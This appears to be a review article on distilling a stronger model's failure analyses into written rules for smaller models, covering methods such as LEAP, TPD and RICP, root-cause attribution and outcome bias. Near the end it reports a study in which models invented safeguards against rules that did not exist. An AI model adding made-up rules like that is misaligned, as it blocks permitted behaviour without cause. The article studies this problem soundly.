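# Teaching smaller AI models with written rules drawn from a stronger model's failure analyses

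## What it means to teach a smaller model with written rules

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by choosing one word, or piece of a word, at a time. It learns to do this by training on a great deal of existing text. *LLMs Unplugged* (2026) illustrates the idea with a classroom exercise in which students tally by hand, in a grid, which word follows which in a text, then roll dice weighted by the tallies to write new sentences. The grid is the model in this exercise, while real models use a neural network, a web of connected calculating units. The strengths of the connections are the model's weights. During training, algorithms adjust the weights when the model makes mistakes, over billions or trillions of examples, as Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues explain in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The weights usually stay fixed after training,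 but the prompt, the text that the model receives as input, changes from one use to the next. It typically contains a question, often preceded by instructions, documents or worked examples.

*Instruction Retrieval at Inference Time for Small Language Models* (Alkiek, Jurgens and Vydiswaran, 2025) reports that a model with 175 billion weights takes up more than 300 gigabytes of memory and needs several data-centre processors. A model with a few billion weights runs on a laptop or a phone, but it holds fewer facts and does worse on problems that call for expertise. Developers therefore look for ways to move some of the large model's ability into the small one.

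The standard way to teach a smaller model is distillation, which *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) traces to 2015 work on image classification. A student model, usually the smaller one, learns to imitate a stronger teacher model. *StatLLaMA* (2026) distinguishes two versions for text. In the first, training pushes the student's probabilities for each next word towards the teacher's. This gives the student a lot of information per word but requires the teacher's probabilities, which companies that sell a model over the internet often withhold. The second version needs only the teacher's finished answers. The developer collects many questions with the teacher's replies and continues the student's training on those pairs, a step known as fine-tuning.

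A student model trained only on fixed examples of good answers has not learned how to continue when its own answer starts to go wrong. On-policy training addresses this by having the student write answers and the teacher guide it on those answers. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) defines on-policy distillation this way.

All of these methods store what the student learns in its weights, where it is hard to find. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes this difficulty to how a model's knowledge is spread across billions of numbers, with no separate part that an auditor could inspect. Fine-tuning also takes computing time and can make a model lose abilities it had.

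### A sentence instead of a thousand answers

Alternatively, the teacher can pass on a sentence such as "check the units before adding". A rule here is a short instruction in ordinary language that should apply to more cases than the one that prompted it. Terms vary, and papers also use "principles", "guidelines", "lessons" and "insights". A rule set is a collection of rules for one student, which some authors call a cheat sheet, a playbook or a memory. A skill is a longer written procedure for a kind of task, which may contain many rules and sometimes includes computer code.

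Suppose a small student model is asked how much water is in a tank that starts with 3 litres after someone pours in 250 millilitres, and it answers 253 litres. A larger teacher model receives the question, the student's working and the correct answer, 3.25 litres. It writes a failure analysis explaining that the student went wrong by adding the two numbers without checking that their units matched. From this analysis, the teacher writes the rule "Check the units before adding, and convert them if they differ."

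The developer still has to find out whether the rule helps, so the student does 100 new problems twice, once without the rule and once with it. These are held-out tasks, meaning they played no part in writing or choosing the rule. Without the rule, the student gets 70 right. It uses the rule on 20 of the problems, 12 of which it had answered wrong without the rule and 8 right. With the rule, 9 of the 12 wrong answers become right (fixes), and 2 of the 8 right answers become wrong (regressions). One of the regressions is on a problem that asks how many bags of flour are in a kitchen with two one-kilogram bags and three 500-gram bags. The student, now alert to units, converts everything to kilograms and answers three and a half instead of five. Because the total score rises from 70 to 77, the developer keeps the rule, and the student reads it before every problem from then on.

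Ren, Liu and Tan (2026), in *Robust Failure, Conservative Repair*, put this balance into a formula. Take the cases in which the rule comes into play, and let π be the share of them that the student would otherwise get wrong. Let f be the fraction of those that the rule fixes, and r the fraction of the remaining, correct ones that it spoils. If the rule changes nothing elsewhere, it raises accuracy exactly when

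π > r / (f + r).

In the invented example, π is 0.6, f is 0.75 and r is 0.25, so π is well above the threshold of 0.25. The rule would fail with a student that rarely made the mistake, because it would have few errors to fix and many correct answers it could spoil.

### In the prompt or in the weights

The student in the example read the rule in its prompt. Its weights never changed, so if the developer deletes the rule, the student goes back to 253 litres. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) raises this as a general objection to written memories, since the ability they provide depends on the text being present. That is acceptable for many purposes, and it lets the developer withdraw a bad rule immediately.

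How the rules are passed to the smaller model also matters. In *TPD*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write principles from the errors of the weaker GPT-3.5, then tried several ways of passing them on. Pasting the list into the prompt raised accuracy on a set of navigation puzzles only from 81.5% to 83.5%, and did not change it on one set of arithmetic problems. When GPT-4 instead used the principles to choose instructive worked examples and revise GPT-3.5's instructions, accuracy on the navigation puzzles reached 97.5%. GPT-3.5 apparently had trouble turning abstract principles into steps. These models are old and the result may not carry over to current ones, but it shows that a model can be given a good rule and still have trouble using it.

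The second route changes the weights. A developer can turn failure analyses into training text. In *QVAC Genesis III* (2026), the teacher receives a question, the student's wrong response and the correct answer, then writes a self-contained training document explaining the error and its correction. Alternatively, the developer can use rules to produce targets for the student to match, as in context distillation, which trains a model without a given text in its prompt to behave like a model that has it. Text that is given only to the teacher's copy of the model during such training is called privileged information.

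The two routes can give opposite results. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) report in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* that a larger teacher's written experience made smaller models worse when placed in their prompts but helped the same models when they were trained on it. Alkiek and colleagues, however, raised the average score of five small models on medical board-exam questions from 64.3% to 74.9% using only text in the prompt. In the first study, the teacher wrote from its own solutions without knowing whether they were correct, and the experimenters joined the notes together. In the second, the teacher knew the correct answers, and each student received only the five instructions closest to its question. These differences may explain the conflicting results, although neither experiment was designed to test that.

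Much of the measured evidence on written rules comes from putting them in the student's prompt, so the reported gains often last only while the rules remain there. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of memory in AI agents (models that act through software tools over many steps), describes a combined approach in which systems first collect experience as text and periodically train it into the model's weights. Experiments in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) suggest that weight training can also improve how an agent uses the experience it has kept.

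### Who writes and who reads

The literature tends to treat as one subject three arrangements that can support rather different conclusions.

Most people picture a stronger teacher model writing rules for a weaker student. Wang and colleagues' experiment is an early and fairly pure example. The student practised on a set of questions, and the teacher discarded errors that it could not recognise as errors. It summarised the rest into principles, and human reviewers deleted any that looked wrong or confusing. A student may improve under this method because the rules correctly diagnose its mistakes, or because they contain knowledge it lacked. Alkiek and colleagues partly separated these two effects, using instructions that contained background facts, a procedure and a list of common mistakes. Only the background facts helped a small model answer questions that it had got wrong on every attempt.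 The procedure and the list helped where the model wavered between options. So, at least in medicine, some of the improvement attributed to learning from mistakes comes from being given the facts.

A model can also write rules for itself. An early example is *In-Context Principle Learning from Mistakes* (Zhang, Madaan and colleagues, 2024). *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used a single model to attempt tasks, reflect on the attempts and edit the resulting playbook, so that no knowledge could come from a stronger model. Any gain must then come from the practice, the feedback or the writing. But a model that misunderstands a task may misunderstand its own failure in the same way.

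A rule that helps one model can lower another's score. Suppose the developer in the invented example gives the units rule to a second student that gets only 2 of the 20 relevant problems wrong. At the same rates as before, the rule should fix one or two answers and spoil four or five, so a rule that raised the first student's score by 7 points would lower the second's by about 3. Researchers call it negative transfer when what was learned on one task or model lowers performance on another. In an early test by Ren and colleagues, a cheat sheet refined on one model's errors did worse than the unrefined version with all four other models they tried, by 1.0 to 3.7 percentage points.

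In *Artifact Distillation*, Ozdayi and Wadhwa (2026) tested all three arrangements. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 write a bank of advice, which they gave to the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, to Opus itself and to Qwen3.5-27B, a model from another company. Averaged over four kinds of task, scores on a 0-to-1 scale rose by 0.071 for Haiku, 0.070 for Qwen and 0.026 for Opus. Opus drew the advice from its own work on the problems, not from any student's errors, which may partly explain why the advice transferred better than Ren and colleagues' rules did. That also makes the result weaker evidence about failure analysis than it first appears.

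### Why people want rules, and what can go wrong

Ye, He and colleagues (2026), in *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution*, list the advantages of changing the text a model is given instead of its weights: people can read the text, it takes effect without retraining, it can be combined and moved between systems, and it cannot make the model forget what it already knew. It can also cost less than using a larger model. On a set of spatial puzzles, Haiku with the bank of advice scored 0.707 against 0.647 for the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 without it, at 60% of Sonnet's cost.

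Some of these advantages come with conditions. Reading advice takes computation each time, and the bank raised Haiku's own cost on those puzzles by about 70%. People can edit the advice, but their edits may make it less effective. When Ozdayi and Wadhwa had a model remove duplicate, trivial and overly specific entries, Haiku's average gain fell from 0.071 to 0.039. Much of the loss seems to have come from removing repetition and concrete examples that the weaker model relied on.

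The more serious worry is that a rule can sound plausible but be wrong, because language models can write a convincing failure analysis whether or not they have found the cause. "Check the units before adding" sounds sensible even if the student knew the units and misread a digit. A rule may also be good advice but have no effect. On word-grouping puzzles, the advice Haiku favoured most was to look for a hidden word shared by the others, but it already did this in 87% of its answers without help, and its score did not improve.

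Written lessons can also do harm. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) had models write lessons after the more reliable of two tools had failed by chance. With such a lesson in the prompt, the models picked the less reliable tool next time in 11.6% of cases, compared with 0.4% with an irrelevant note, even though they could see the record of both tools' reliability.

The damage could be counted in that experiment because the right choice was known, but for many rules it isn't known. An unverifiable guideline is a rule whose truth or benefit nobody can check with the available labels, tests or outcomes. An example is advice to be more cautious with requests whose consequences no one ever observes. Such a guideline can be as clear and sound as sensible as the one about units, so a reader can't tell the two kinds apart from the wording.

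## How a stronger model turns errors into rules

Most methods for writing rules from failures follow the same steps. The developer collects the student's errors, and the teacher explains them. Similar errors are grouped, and the teacher writes rules for each group and merges them into one list. Four research teams published versions of this procedure in 2024, using models that are long out of date. Later methods keep most of these steps and have some of the same problems.

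### Collecting the errors

The first step needs questions with known answers. The student attempts them, and the output is an error set. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieved In-Context Principles from Previous Mistakes*, define it for their method, RICP, as

D_neg = {(xᵢ, r̂ᵢ, yᵢ) | ŷᵢ ≠ yᵢ, (xᵢ, yᵢ) ∈ D_train}.

Here D_train holds practice questions x with their correct answers y. For each question, the student writes out its reasoning, r̂, and a final answer, ŷ. If ŷ differs from y, the question, the reasoning and the correct answer go into the error set, D_neg. Only the final answer is checked, so the teacher never receives bad reasoning that reaches the correct answer by luck, but it does receive sound answers marked wrong because of a faulty answer key. On GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, this produced 1,622 errors for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 1,118 for Qwen-Turbo.

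LEAP (short for Learning Principles), the 2024 method of Zhang and colleagues, works with far less material, usually three worked examples. One model does every step. To produce mistakes it can learn from, it solves each example 15 times without seeing the worked solution, at a setting that makes its output vary, and keeps the wrong attempts. These are errors the model can make, but not necessarily the ones it usually makes. The whole process takes about 34 calls to the model.

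In TPD (Teaching via Principle Discovery), Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 write a method and some worked examples before GPT-3.5 tried any practice questions. The errors they collected were therefore the ones GPT-3.5 still made after a first round of teaching. They skipped the error step for three symbolic tasks, such as joining the last letters of several names. On these tasks, GPT-3.5 followed the method but got individual letters wrong, and they saw no general principle that would fix that.

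### Explaining each error

The teacher now receives one entry from the error set and returns an explanation with some advice. In an example from LEAP, the model was asked for the logarithm of 9 to base 1/3 and answered 2 instead of −2. After comparing its attempt with the correct solution, it wrote that it is crucial to calculate the powers of the base accurately, and added a definition of a logarithm. The model was later asked for the logarithm of 125√5 to base √5. It answered 7/2 with only worked examples in its prompt, but gave the correct answer, 7, when the principle was added.

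LEAP prompts the model to compare the two answers and the reasoning behind them, and to look for the general principle instead of dwelling on the one case. RICP's teacher, GPT-4-Turbo, writes a short reason, such as "Overlooking Details", which is useful for sorting, and several more detailed insights for the student. *Concept Distillation from Strong to Weak Models via Hypotheses-to-Theories Prompting* (Boateng, Becker and colleagues, 2024) calls the teacher, GPT-4o, twice, first to list reasons for the failure and then to write rules, called concepts, from that list. For agents that use software tools, *RIMRULE* (2026) has the model compare the failed run with a correct one and pick out the original mistake, leaving aside the errors that followed from it.

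Researchers disagree about whether written explanations of errors help. *No Need for Explanations* (2025) found that models did better on maths problems, on average, when the prompt showed wrong and right answers side by side without explaining what had gone wrong. Zhang and colleagues had earlier concluded that explicit principles were key. They re-ran an existing method that also puts wrong answers in the prompt, and found that it did no better than ordinary worked examples once they extracted the final answers properly. The disagreement matters less for large sets of errors, because pasting a thousand failed attempts into every prompt is impractical. The errors have to be compressed somehow, and turning them into rules is one way to do that.

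### Grouping similar errors

A thousand explanations contain a lot of repetition. To sort them, RICP uses a separate program to turn each explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The K-means algorithm then divides the errors into as many groups as the developer asks for. The teacher reads a few errors from each group and writes task-level principles, which the student sees with every question. One principle for GPT-3.5-Turbo was "Pay attention to units and conversion factors."

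RICP adds a second layer of principles, chosen for each new question. The program finds the most similar past errors in each group, clusters their insights to remove near-duplicates, and picks a few as question-level principles. The teacher has already produced the insights, so this step takes little compute. In one case, a pizza delivery cost $15 and the customer wanted to add a tip of one fifth. GPT-3.5-Turbo gave the total as $3, which is only the tip. With the principles in its prompt, including one about checking that a sum includes every component, it answered $18.

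When Sun and colleagues picked insights at random instead of by matching, the student sometimes did worse than with none at all. Storing more errors didn't help much. On a set of logic questions, Qwen-Turbo's accuracy with worked examples was 48.2% with both 500 and 3,000 stored errors.

K-means puts every error into a group, even odd ones that don't fit anywhere. *Prompt-Level Distillation* (Badhe and Shah, 2026) uses DBSCAN, an algorithm that forms groups where many similar texts lie close together and discards the rest. The number of groups depends on how close the texts must be. On a task about contracts, a strict setting produced 27 groups and a prompt of about 6,400 tokens (words or pieces of words), and Gemini 2 Flash scored 0.79. A loose setting produced 14 groups with more generic instructions, and the score was 0.80. An intermediate setting with 17 groups scored highest, at 0.83.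 Discarding outliers keeps accidental rules out of the prompt, but it also discards rare errors that are serious.

### Writing the rules and merging them

In TPD, GPT-4 writes the initial principles from a sample of errors, then goes through the remaining errors one at a time and judges whether the existing list could correct each of them. It adds a principle only when it judges that the list could not, which keeps the list short. But TPD doesn't check these judgements by having GPT-3.5 retry the questions with the list.

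LEAP's model instead condenses all its explanations into a few general principles, and could lose much of what it had learned. GPT-4's list for puzzles about the order of three objects told the model to be engaging and avoid jargon, but contained nothing about putting objects in order. Two other lists included advice to have no more than eight principles, which GPT-4 had apparently copied from its instructions for condensing. Nine of the published lists are about this vague. With them, GPT-4's scores changed by between −1.2 and +2.8 points. The largest gain, which was probably due to chance, came on a seven-object version of the ordering puzzle, with a list about clarity, relevance and length. Specific lists didn't always help. One about drawn shapes raised GPT-4's score by 4.4 points, but one about matching brackets lowered it by 2.8.

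Rules can also contradict each other, especially when each comes from a single case. Badhe and Shah's teacher model derived conflicting rules from contracts that required the return of confidential information "upon request". Under the rule from one contract, this wording supports the claim that the information must be returned when the contract ends, while under the rule from another, the wording doesn't address that claim. A model that merges the two rules has to detect the conflict and determine which reading is right.

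In *One Skill Takes Over*, Razmara, Azizi and Aryashad (2026) studied merging on its own, using rules that did not come from failures. They wrote 16 pairs of rule files, each pair for the same job, such as writing a bug report, and used a program to check which rules each output followed. Seven models followed 93% to 99% of a file's rules when given that file alone. With both files in the prompt, the figure fell to 61% or 62%, and most outputs followed one file and ignored the other, even where the rules were compatible. Merging the two files into one largely solved the problem if a strong model did the merging. Qwen3-4B, a small model, followed 79% of the compatible rules when it had merged the files itself, and 98% when Claude Opus 5.5 had merged them. So even a student that can write its own rules may need a teacher to combine them. Claude's merged files ended with a worked example that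 followed both sets of rules, and removing it lowered the scores of four smaller models by 9 to 25 points.

### What the methods achieved

Zhang and colleagues compared each model's scores under LEAP with its scores when given the same worked examples but no principles. LEAP raised GPT-4's score from 72.1% to 79.6% on DROP, which tests calculation and logic over a passage of text, and from 36.4% to 39.7% on HotpotQA, where each question requires several facts. On GSM8K, the score rose only slightly, from 93.6% to 94.2%. Llama-2-chat-70B, a weaker model, did not benefit. Its GSM8K score fell from 52.5% to between 49.8% and 51.0% with principles written by GPT-4, apparently because it did not follow them.

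LEAP's broadest result is weaker than its main figure suggests. On 14 reasoning tasks from Big-Bench Hard, either the individual principles or the condensed list beat the baseline in 37 of 42 combinations of task and model, but the researchers selected those tasks because the differences there were the most meaningful. On the other 13 tasks, the same comparison favours LEAP in only 10 of 39 combinations, though the baseline was already perfect in six of the 39. Changes in individual answers also varied by task. On a scheduling task, LEAP corrected 31 answers and got 10 wrong that had been right, while on a task about humorous misspellings of names it corrected 14 and got 38 wrong that had been right.

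Compared with a prompt containing three worked examples, TPD raised GPT-3.5's score from 68.5% to 76.5% on date puzzles and from 84.5% to 93.5% on working out the shapes of matrices, but only from 74.5% to 75.4% on GSM8K. This may be because the GSM8K principles were less specific. The matrix list included usable instructions such as "Use np.matmul for matrix multiplication", while the GSM8K list included advice to make sure the arithmetic was correct. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the GSM8K errors being too varied to fit into a few principles. The larger gains aren't entirely due to the principles, because TPD's prompt also had six worked examples instead of three, and three of the six were chosen because the student's errors on those questions broke the most principles. Asking the student to criticise and revise its answers using the principles made it worse on all five tasks, because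 it tended to assume that its first answer was wrong and rewrite it.

RICP had smaller but steadier effects. It raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's average score over seven benchmarks from 55.3% to 59.6% when the model reasoned step by step without worked examples, and from 61.1% to 63.6% when it had them. Qwen-Turbo gained 2.3 and 1.8 points in the same two conditions. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored higher with only worked examples (61.1%) than with only principles (59.6%), so a developer who can use only one should probably choose the examples.

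Concept Distillation filters rules before giving them to the student permanently. GPT-4o first removes duplicates and rules that are too narrow. In an optional second check, the student gets the new rules in its prompt and retries the question it failed, along with similar questions from a validation set or from GPT-4o. Boateng and colleagues recommend keeping the rules only if the student gets at least 80% right. This check catches rules that don't help with the problem that prompted them, but it would miss a rule that worsens answers to quite different questions. It is also much weaker than a statistical test on held-out tasks.

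With the resulting prompts, GPT-3.5 rose from 85% to 96% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and the small model Phi-3-mini rose from 48% to 82%. On an arithmetic benchmark, Mistral-7B rose from 41% to 67%, a gain of 26 points, though the paper lists it as 20%. The starting prompts were very bare, however. The one for HumanEval was two generic sentences, and the rules added to it included reminders to handle edge cases and to be accurate. When the researchers simply asked for step-by-step reasoning, Phi-3-mini reached 91% on HumanEval and Mistral-7B reached 72% on the arithmetic benchmark, both better than with the rules. GPT-3.5 did worse than with the rules, scoring 45% on HumanEval.

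The method seems more useful where the rules contain information the student could not have worked out. In an industrial case study, GPT-3.5 translated office workers' questions into a database query language and got none of the queries about people right. With the distilled rules, it got about 76% of them right. The rules covered which properties the database had, how to match names and how to write "yesterday". The teacher also replaced the name in an example query about a meeting with Ann with a placeholder, so that the student could reuse the pattern for anyone.

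### Whether the teacher needs failures

Prompt-Level Distillation first draws an instruction from every training example, whether or not the student would have got it wrong. The teacher, Gemini 3 Flash, receives the example with its correct label, explains why the label is right, and turns the explanation into a general instruction. DBSCAN groups the instructions, and a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, merges each group into one rule. The student's errors are used only in the last step, when the student answers the training questions with the merged rules and Gemini 3 Pro revises the rules after reading some of the student's wrong and right answers.

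Badhe and Shah measured the rules before and after that last phase, which gives a rough idea of how much the failures contributed. These are their results for Gemma-3 4B, a model with about four billion weights:

| Task | No rules | Rules before the student's errors | Rules after revision | Fine-tuning instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Contract-NLI | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
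| LogiQA | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

In this version of StereoSet, the model classifies sentences by whether they concern gender, race, profession or religion. In Contract-NLI, it decides whether a contract supports a claim, contradicts it or does neither. LogiQA consists of logic questions from exams. The LogiQA figures are accuracy, while the others are macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives each category equal weight.

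Nearly all of the improvement came before the teacher had seen any of the student's mistakes. The teacher can therefore write useful rules without seeing failures, at least for classification tasks with plenty of labelled examples. The StereoSet rules help explain why. They are essentially four labelling conventions, such as counting nationality as race, which the teacher can learn as well from any labelled example as from a failure. The teacher, Gemini 3 Flash, also improved from 0.77 to 0.86 on Contract-NLI when given the finished rules, so they must have contained something from the labels that it did not apply without them.

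The failures helped correct existing rules. An early rule for contracts treated any mention of words like "decompile" as a sign that the contract banned reverse engineering. The revised rule required an explicit ban and treated a clause that permitted reverse engineering under some conditions as evidence against a ban. Such repairs raised the score by 0.02 on Contract-NLI and gave no gain on StereoSet. Another student model, Mistral Small 3.1, fell from 0.57 to 0.56 on LogiQA.

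Analysing failures may still be the best use of the teacher's time when a developer has few labels, or has long agent runs that are expensive to read. The teacher in this experiment worked through 7,191 labelled contract examples, and with about a thousand, Gemini 2 Flash scored 0.77 instead of 0.83. Badhe and Shah did not compare rules from failures with rules from an equal number of ordinary examples, which would show whether failures are the better choice.

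### Choices in the design

Most of these methods give the teacher the correct answer. The teacher can then comment on problems it could not have solved, but it can also easily reason backwards from the answer to a plausible story about the mistake. TPD uses the answers only to detect errors, and drops the errors that GPT-4 cannot recognise by itself. The remaining explanations are perhaps more trustworthy, but the student gets no help with problems that are hard for both models. When there is a score but no correct answers, *RIMRULE* suggests having the teacher propose several rules and keeping the one that scores best.

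Reading errors one at a time is simple and keeps each explanation close to the facts. But a single case fits many rules, which is how the contradictory contract instructions arose. A teacher that reads several errors from the same group can see what they have in common, but it also tends to leave out exceptions. Badhe and Shah found that the merging model often dropped instructions for rare labels and edge cases, and that the revision phase was needed to restore them.

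The hardest choice is how general a rule should be, and the evidence is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found no pattern in when the condensed list beat the individual principles, and advised trying both. With individual principles, Gemini Pro's score on HotpotQA fell from 28.3% to 23.7%. They thought these principles were correct but too closely tied to the original examples. In RICP, removing the question-level principles generally hurt performance more than removing the task-level ones, which supports giving specific advice as long as it is matched to the right question. Rules can also include their own limits. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) uses one prompt for errors that no rule covers and another to add a list of exceptions to rules that proved too broad.

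Only TPD has people read the rules as part of the method, and Wang and colleagues do not report how many principles the reviewers deleted or whether the deletions improved the student's score. Badhe and Shah recommend their approach for law and finance because people can check all the logic, although their experiments did not include such a check. It would be feasible, since a lawyer could read the contract rules, about 4,600 tokens, in half an hour. RICP is much harder to review because it assembles a different set of insights for each question from a store built on more than a thousand errors. A reviewer could approve every insight separately and still never see the combination that a student receives.

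## When a failure is blamed on the wrong cause

An agent in an online shop tries to check out and gets an error because the account has no payment method. A model reading the log could write a narrow rule that tells the agent to add a payment method whenever that error appears, or a broader rule that tells it to check the cart, address and payment method before every checkout. The rule it writes depends on what it identifies as the cause of the failure.

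*Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (Fang, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a model works backwards from a failure and separates several kinds of cause. The immediate cause directly triggered the failure. In the paper's example, it is a checkout request without a payment method. The proximate cause is a recent decision that made the failure possible, such as starting the checkout. The root cause is where the chain began, perhaps that the agent never looked up what a checkout requires. It can come long before the failure, so an agent that fails at step 15 may have gone wrong at step 3. The model also lists contributing factors.

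Fang and colleagues tried the method on AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday tasks in shopping, email and other apps. With tips from earlier runs, a GPT-4.1 agent completed 73.2% of new tasks, up from 69.6%. It completed every version of a task in 64.3% of scenarios, up from 50.0%. But the tips came from successes as well as failures, and the experiments compared ways of extracting and retrieving them. The results don't show how much the analysis of causes contributed or how often it was correct.

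### Finding the step that went wrong

The most obvious error in a log is often a symptom of an earlier one. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) points out that later steps can look worse than the original mistake because they inherit it. In an example from *DeFA* (2026), an agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, compares two rankings incorrectly at step 16 and reports the resulting wrong count at step 19. *DeFA* treats a step as the root cause if a correct alternative was possible there and taking it would have turned the failure into a success. A language model judges this by reading the log, without rerunning the task from that step, so the result is an estimate.

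Models can be very bad at finding the step that caused a failure. In tests reported by *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 read whole failed runs and identified the decisive step in only 2% to 4% of cases. A version in which the judge was given the solution scored 2.1%. A more structured analysis did far better but still reached only 28% to 31%. These models are no longer current, but the results are a reason for caution about methods that give a teacher model a long log and the correct answer and ask it what went wrong.

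Sometimes the log fits several causes equally well. A timeout, for example, can come from a slow server or from badly written code. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*, generated 200 deliberately ambiguous failures and had models judge each one twice from the same log, once as the agent that did the work and once as an outside reviewer. In the 100 cases that involved two agents, GPT-5.1 changed its verdict 26 times. In 23 of those, it blamed outside circumstances when playing the agent and blamed the agent when playing the reviewer.

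### A sound decision that fails by chance

Even a complete and accurate log can mislead if the agent did nothing wrong. Outcome bias means judging a decision by its result instead of by what the agent knew at the time. Nakayashiki's experiment with two tools measured how much this bias affects written lessons and, through them, the next decision.

The experiment used 256 synthetic worlds, each a recurring job such as exporting sales records, with two tools that differed only in reliability. The better tool had succeeded in 80% to 93% of its recent runs and the worse one in 50% to 70%. In one sample world, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs and the worse one in 145 of 240. One more failure would bring the better tool's record to 202 of 241, which still rounds to 84%, so a single failure is no reason to switch.

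In the previous run, which was scripted, an agent chose either the better or the worse of two tools, and the experimenter assigned the outcome. A model then wrote a lesson from that run using the published instructions of ReasoningBank, a memory system for agents with separate instructions for successes and failures. A fresh session of the same model received the full record of both tools, the result of the previous run and one saved note, and named the tool it would call first. Nakayashiki fixed the protocol publicly in advance and collected 90,084 valid answers from 11 models.

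As noted earlier, the lesson from a chance failure raised the share choosing the worse tool to 11.6%, from 0.4% with an irrelevant fact. To separate the effect of the lesson from any effect of the bad news itself, Nakayashiki also measured the same choices after a success. Let F and S be the percentages choosing the worse tool after a reported failure and a reported success. The effect of the lesson is then

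(F_lesson − S_lesson) − (F_irrelevant − S_irrelevant) = (11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 points,

with a 95% interval of 9.7 to 12.6. The readers in each comparison had the same information about the tools, and only the note differed.

Two further conditions paired each outcome of the previous run with a lesson from the opposite outcome. The models chose the worse tool in 0.4% of cases when the run had failed but the lesson came from a success, and in 0.2% when the run had succeeded but the lesson came from a failure. So the damage came from the combination of a reported failure and a lesson from a failure. No model saw a note that repeated the failure without giving advice, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the advice and how much from the repetition.

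Not all of the 11.6% was clearly wrong, either. The effect was 4.2 points in the half of the worlds where the record stated that failures were independent one-off events, and 18.1 points in the other half, where a reader could reasonably suspect that the tool was still broken. The 4.2-point figure is therefore the better estimate of plain error, at least in this setting.

The example lessons suggest two ways a chance failure can produce a misleading lesson. After a failed backup, Qwen 3.8 Max advised trying the other tool immediately in the same run. This is reasonable when the run allows another attempt, but the next reader applied it to a new run and began with the worse tool. Grok 4.7 drew the more dubious conclusion that "Historical success rate is a weak tie-break, not a health check," even though, according to the record in that world, there had been no outages. Claude Opus 5.5, by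 contrast, wrote in one lesson that a single failure was expected variation and that the choice had been sound.

Lucky successes had no matching effect. After the worse tool happened to work, models chose it again in 0.4% of cases with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant fact. DeepSeek V4 Pro was a partial exception, choosing it in 8 of 256 worlds with the lesson and in none without it. One possible explanation is that ReasoningBank's failure instruction is to explain why the run failed and how to prevent it, which presupposes that something needs fixing. After a lucky success, the record still contains evidence against the worse tool. Nakayashiki did not test this explanation, and the scripts also differed in that the agent gave a reason for choosing the better tool but none for choosing the worse one.

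The experiment was narrow. Each model read one lesson once and named a tool without running it, and the results don't show how often real agents face such choices. The models also had the full record, so an agent that has only the lesson might do worse.

### Allowing the writer to change nothing

Nakayashiki tried two changes to the writing instruction. The first added three sentences asking the writer to judge whether the decision was sound given what was known beforehand, and to recommend a different action only if it wasn't. The second used the same instruction after successes and failures, and told the writer to say so if nothing needed to change. The table shows how often models then chose the worse tool after the better one failed by chance.

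| Model | Original instruction | "No change" allowed | Judge the decision | Irrelevant fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 6.6% | 33.1% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 3.1% | 16.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 18.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 0.4% | 10.5% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 6.3% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Average of all 11 models | 11.6% | 3.1% | 7.5% | 0.4% |

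The five models without their own row were much less affected. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after a chance failure, whichever of these instructions produced the lesson. Under the original instruction, Claude Haiku 5.5 chose the worse tool in 5% of cases and GPT-6 Luna in 3%.

Permission to change nothing seems to be the better remedy on average, though it helped Mistral Large 4 only a little and helped Grok 4.7 less than the other remedy did. It also changed two things at once, so part of the gain may come from using the same instruction for both outcomes.

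Models can also invent a failure when their instructions assume one. In *Phantom Guardrails* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), five models read logs of a simple board game and proposed safeguards. Every move was legal, but the instruction mentioned failing games, and in some games a square happened to repeat. In 15 of 60 runs, the models added a safeguard against breaking a rule that did not exist. One model accounted for 11 of the 15. In single proposals, the models never did this when the instruction didn't assume failures, or when the logs had no repeated square. But they invented the rule again when they worked in a loop that kept asking for additions, which is a concern for any system that expects a new rule after every batch of errors.

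Developers can build the same caution into their prompts. The prompt in *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) gives the writer the option of producing no lessons. It also forbids a failure lesson when an appropriate action merely got an unhelpful response, or a success lesson when a bad action happened to succeed.

Instructions that encourage a writer to treat single failures as bad luck might make the writer slower to notice when a tool really has broken. Nobody has measured this effect here, since none of the failures in Nakayashiki's experiment meant that a tool had become less reliable.

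### Tying each claimed cause to an observation

Another approach is to let the reader check the lessons, since some will be wrong. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) call this evidence-linked memory in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*. In their system, WikiTrace, a model reads one past run, is told only whether it succeeded, and explains the result. For each claimed cause of a failure, the model must name something the agent did or didn't do, and the observation that shows it went wrong. It then writes up to three lessons, each linked to the explanation and to the raw log.

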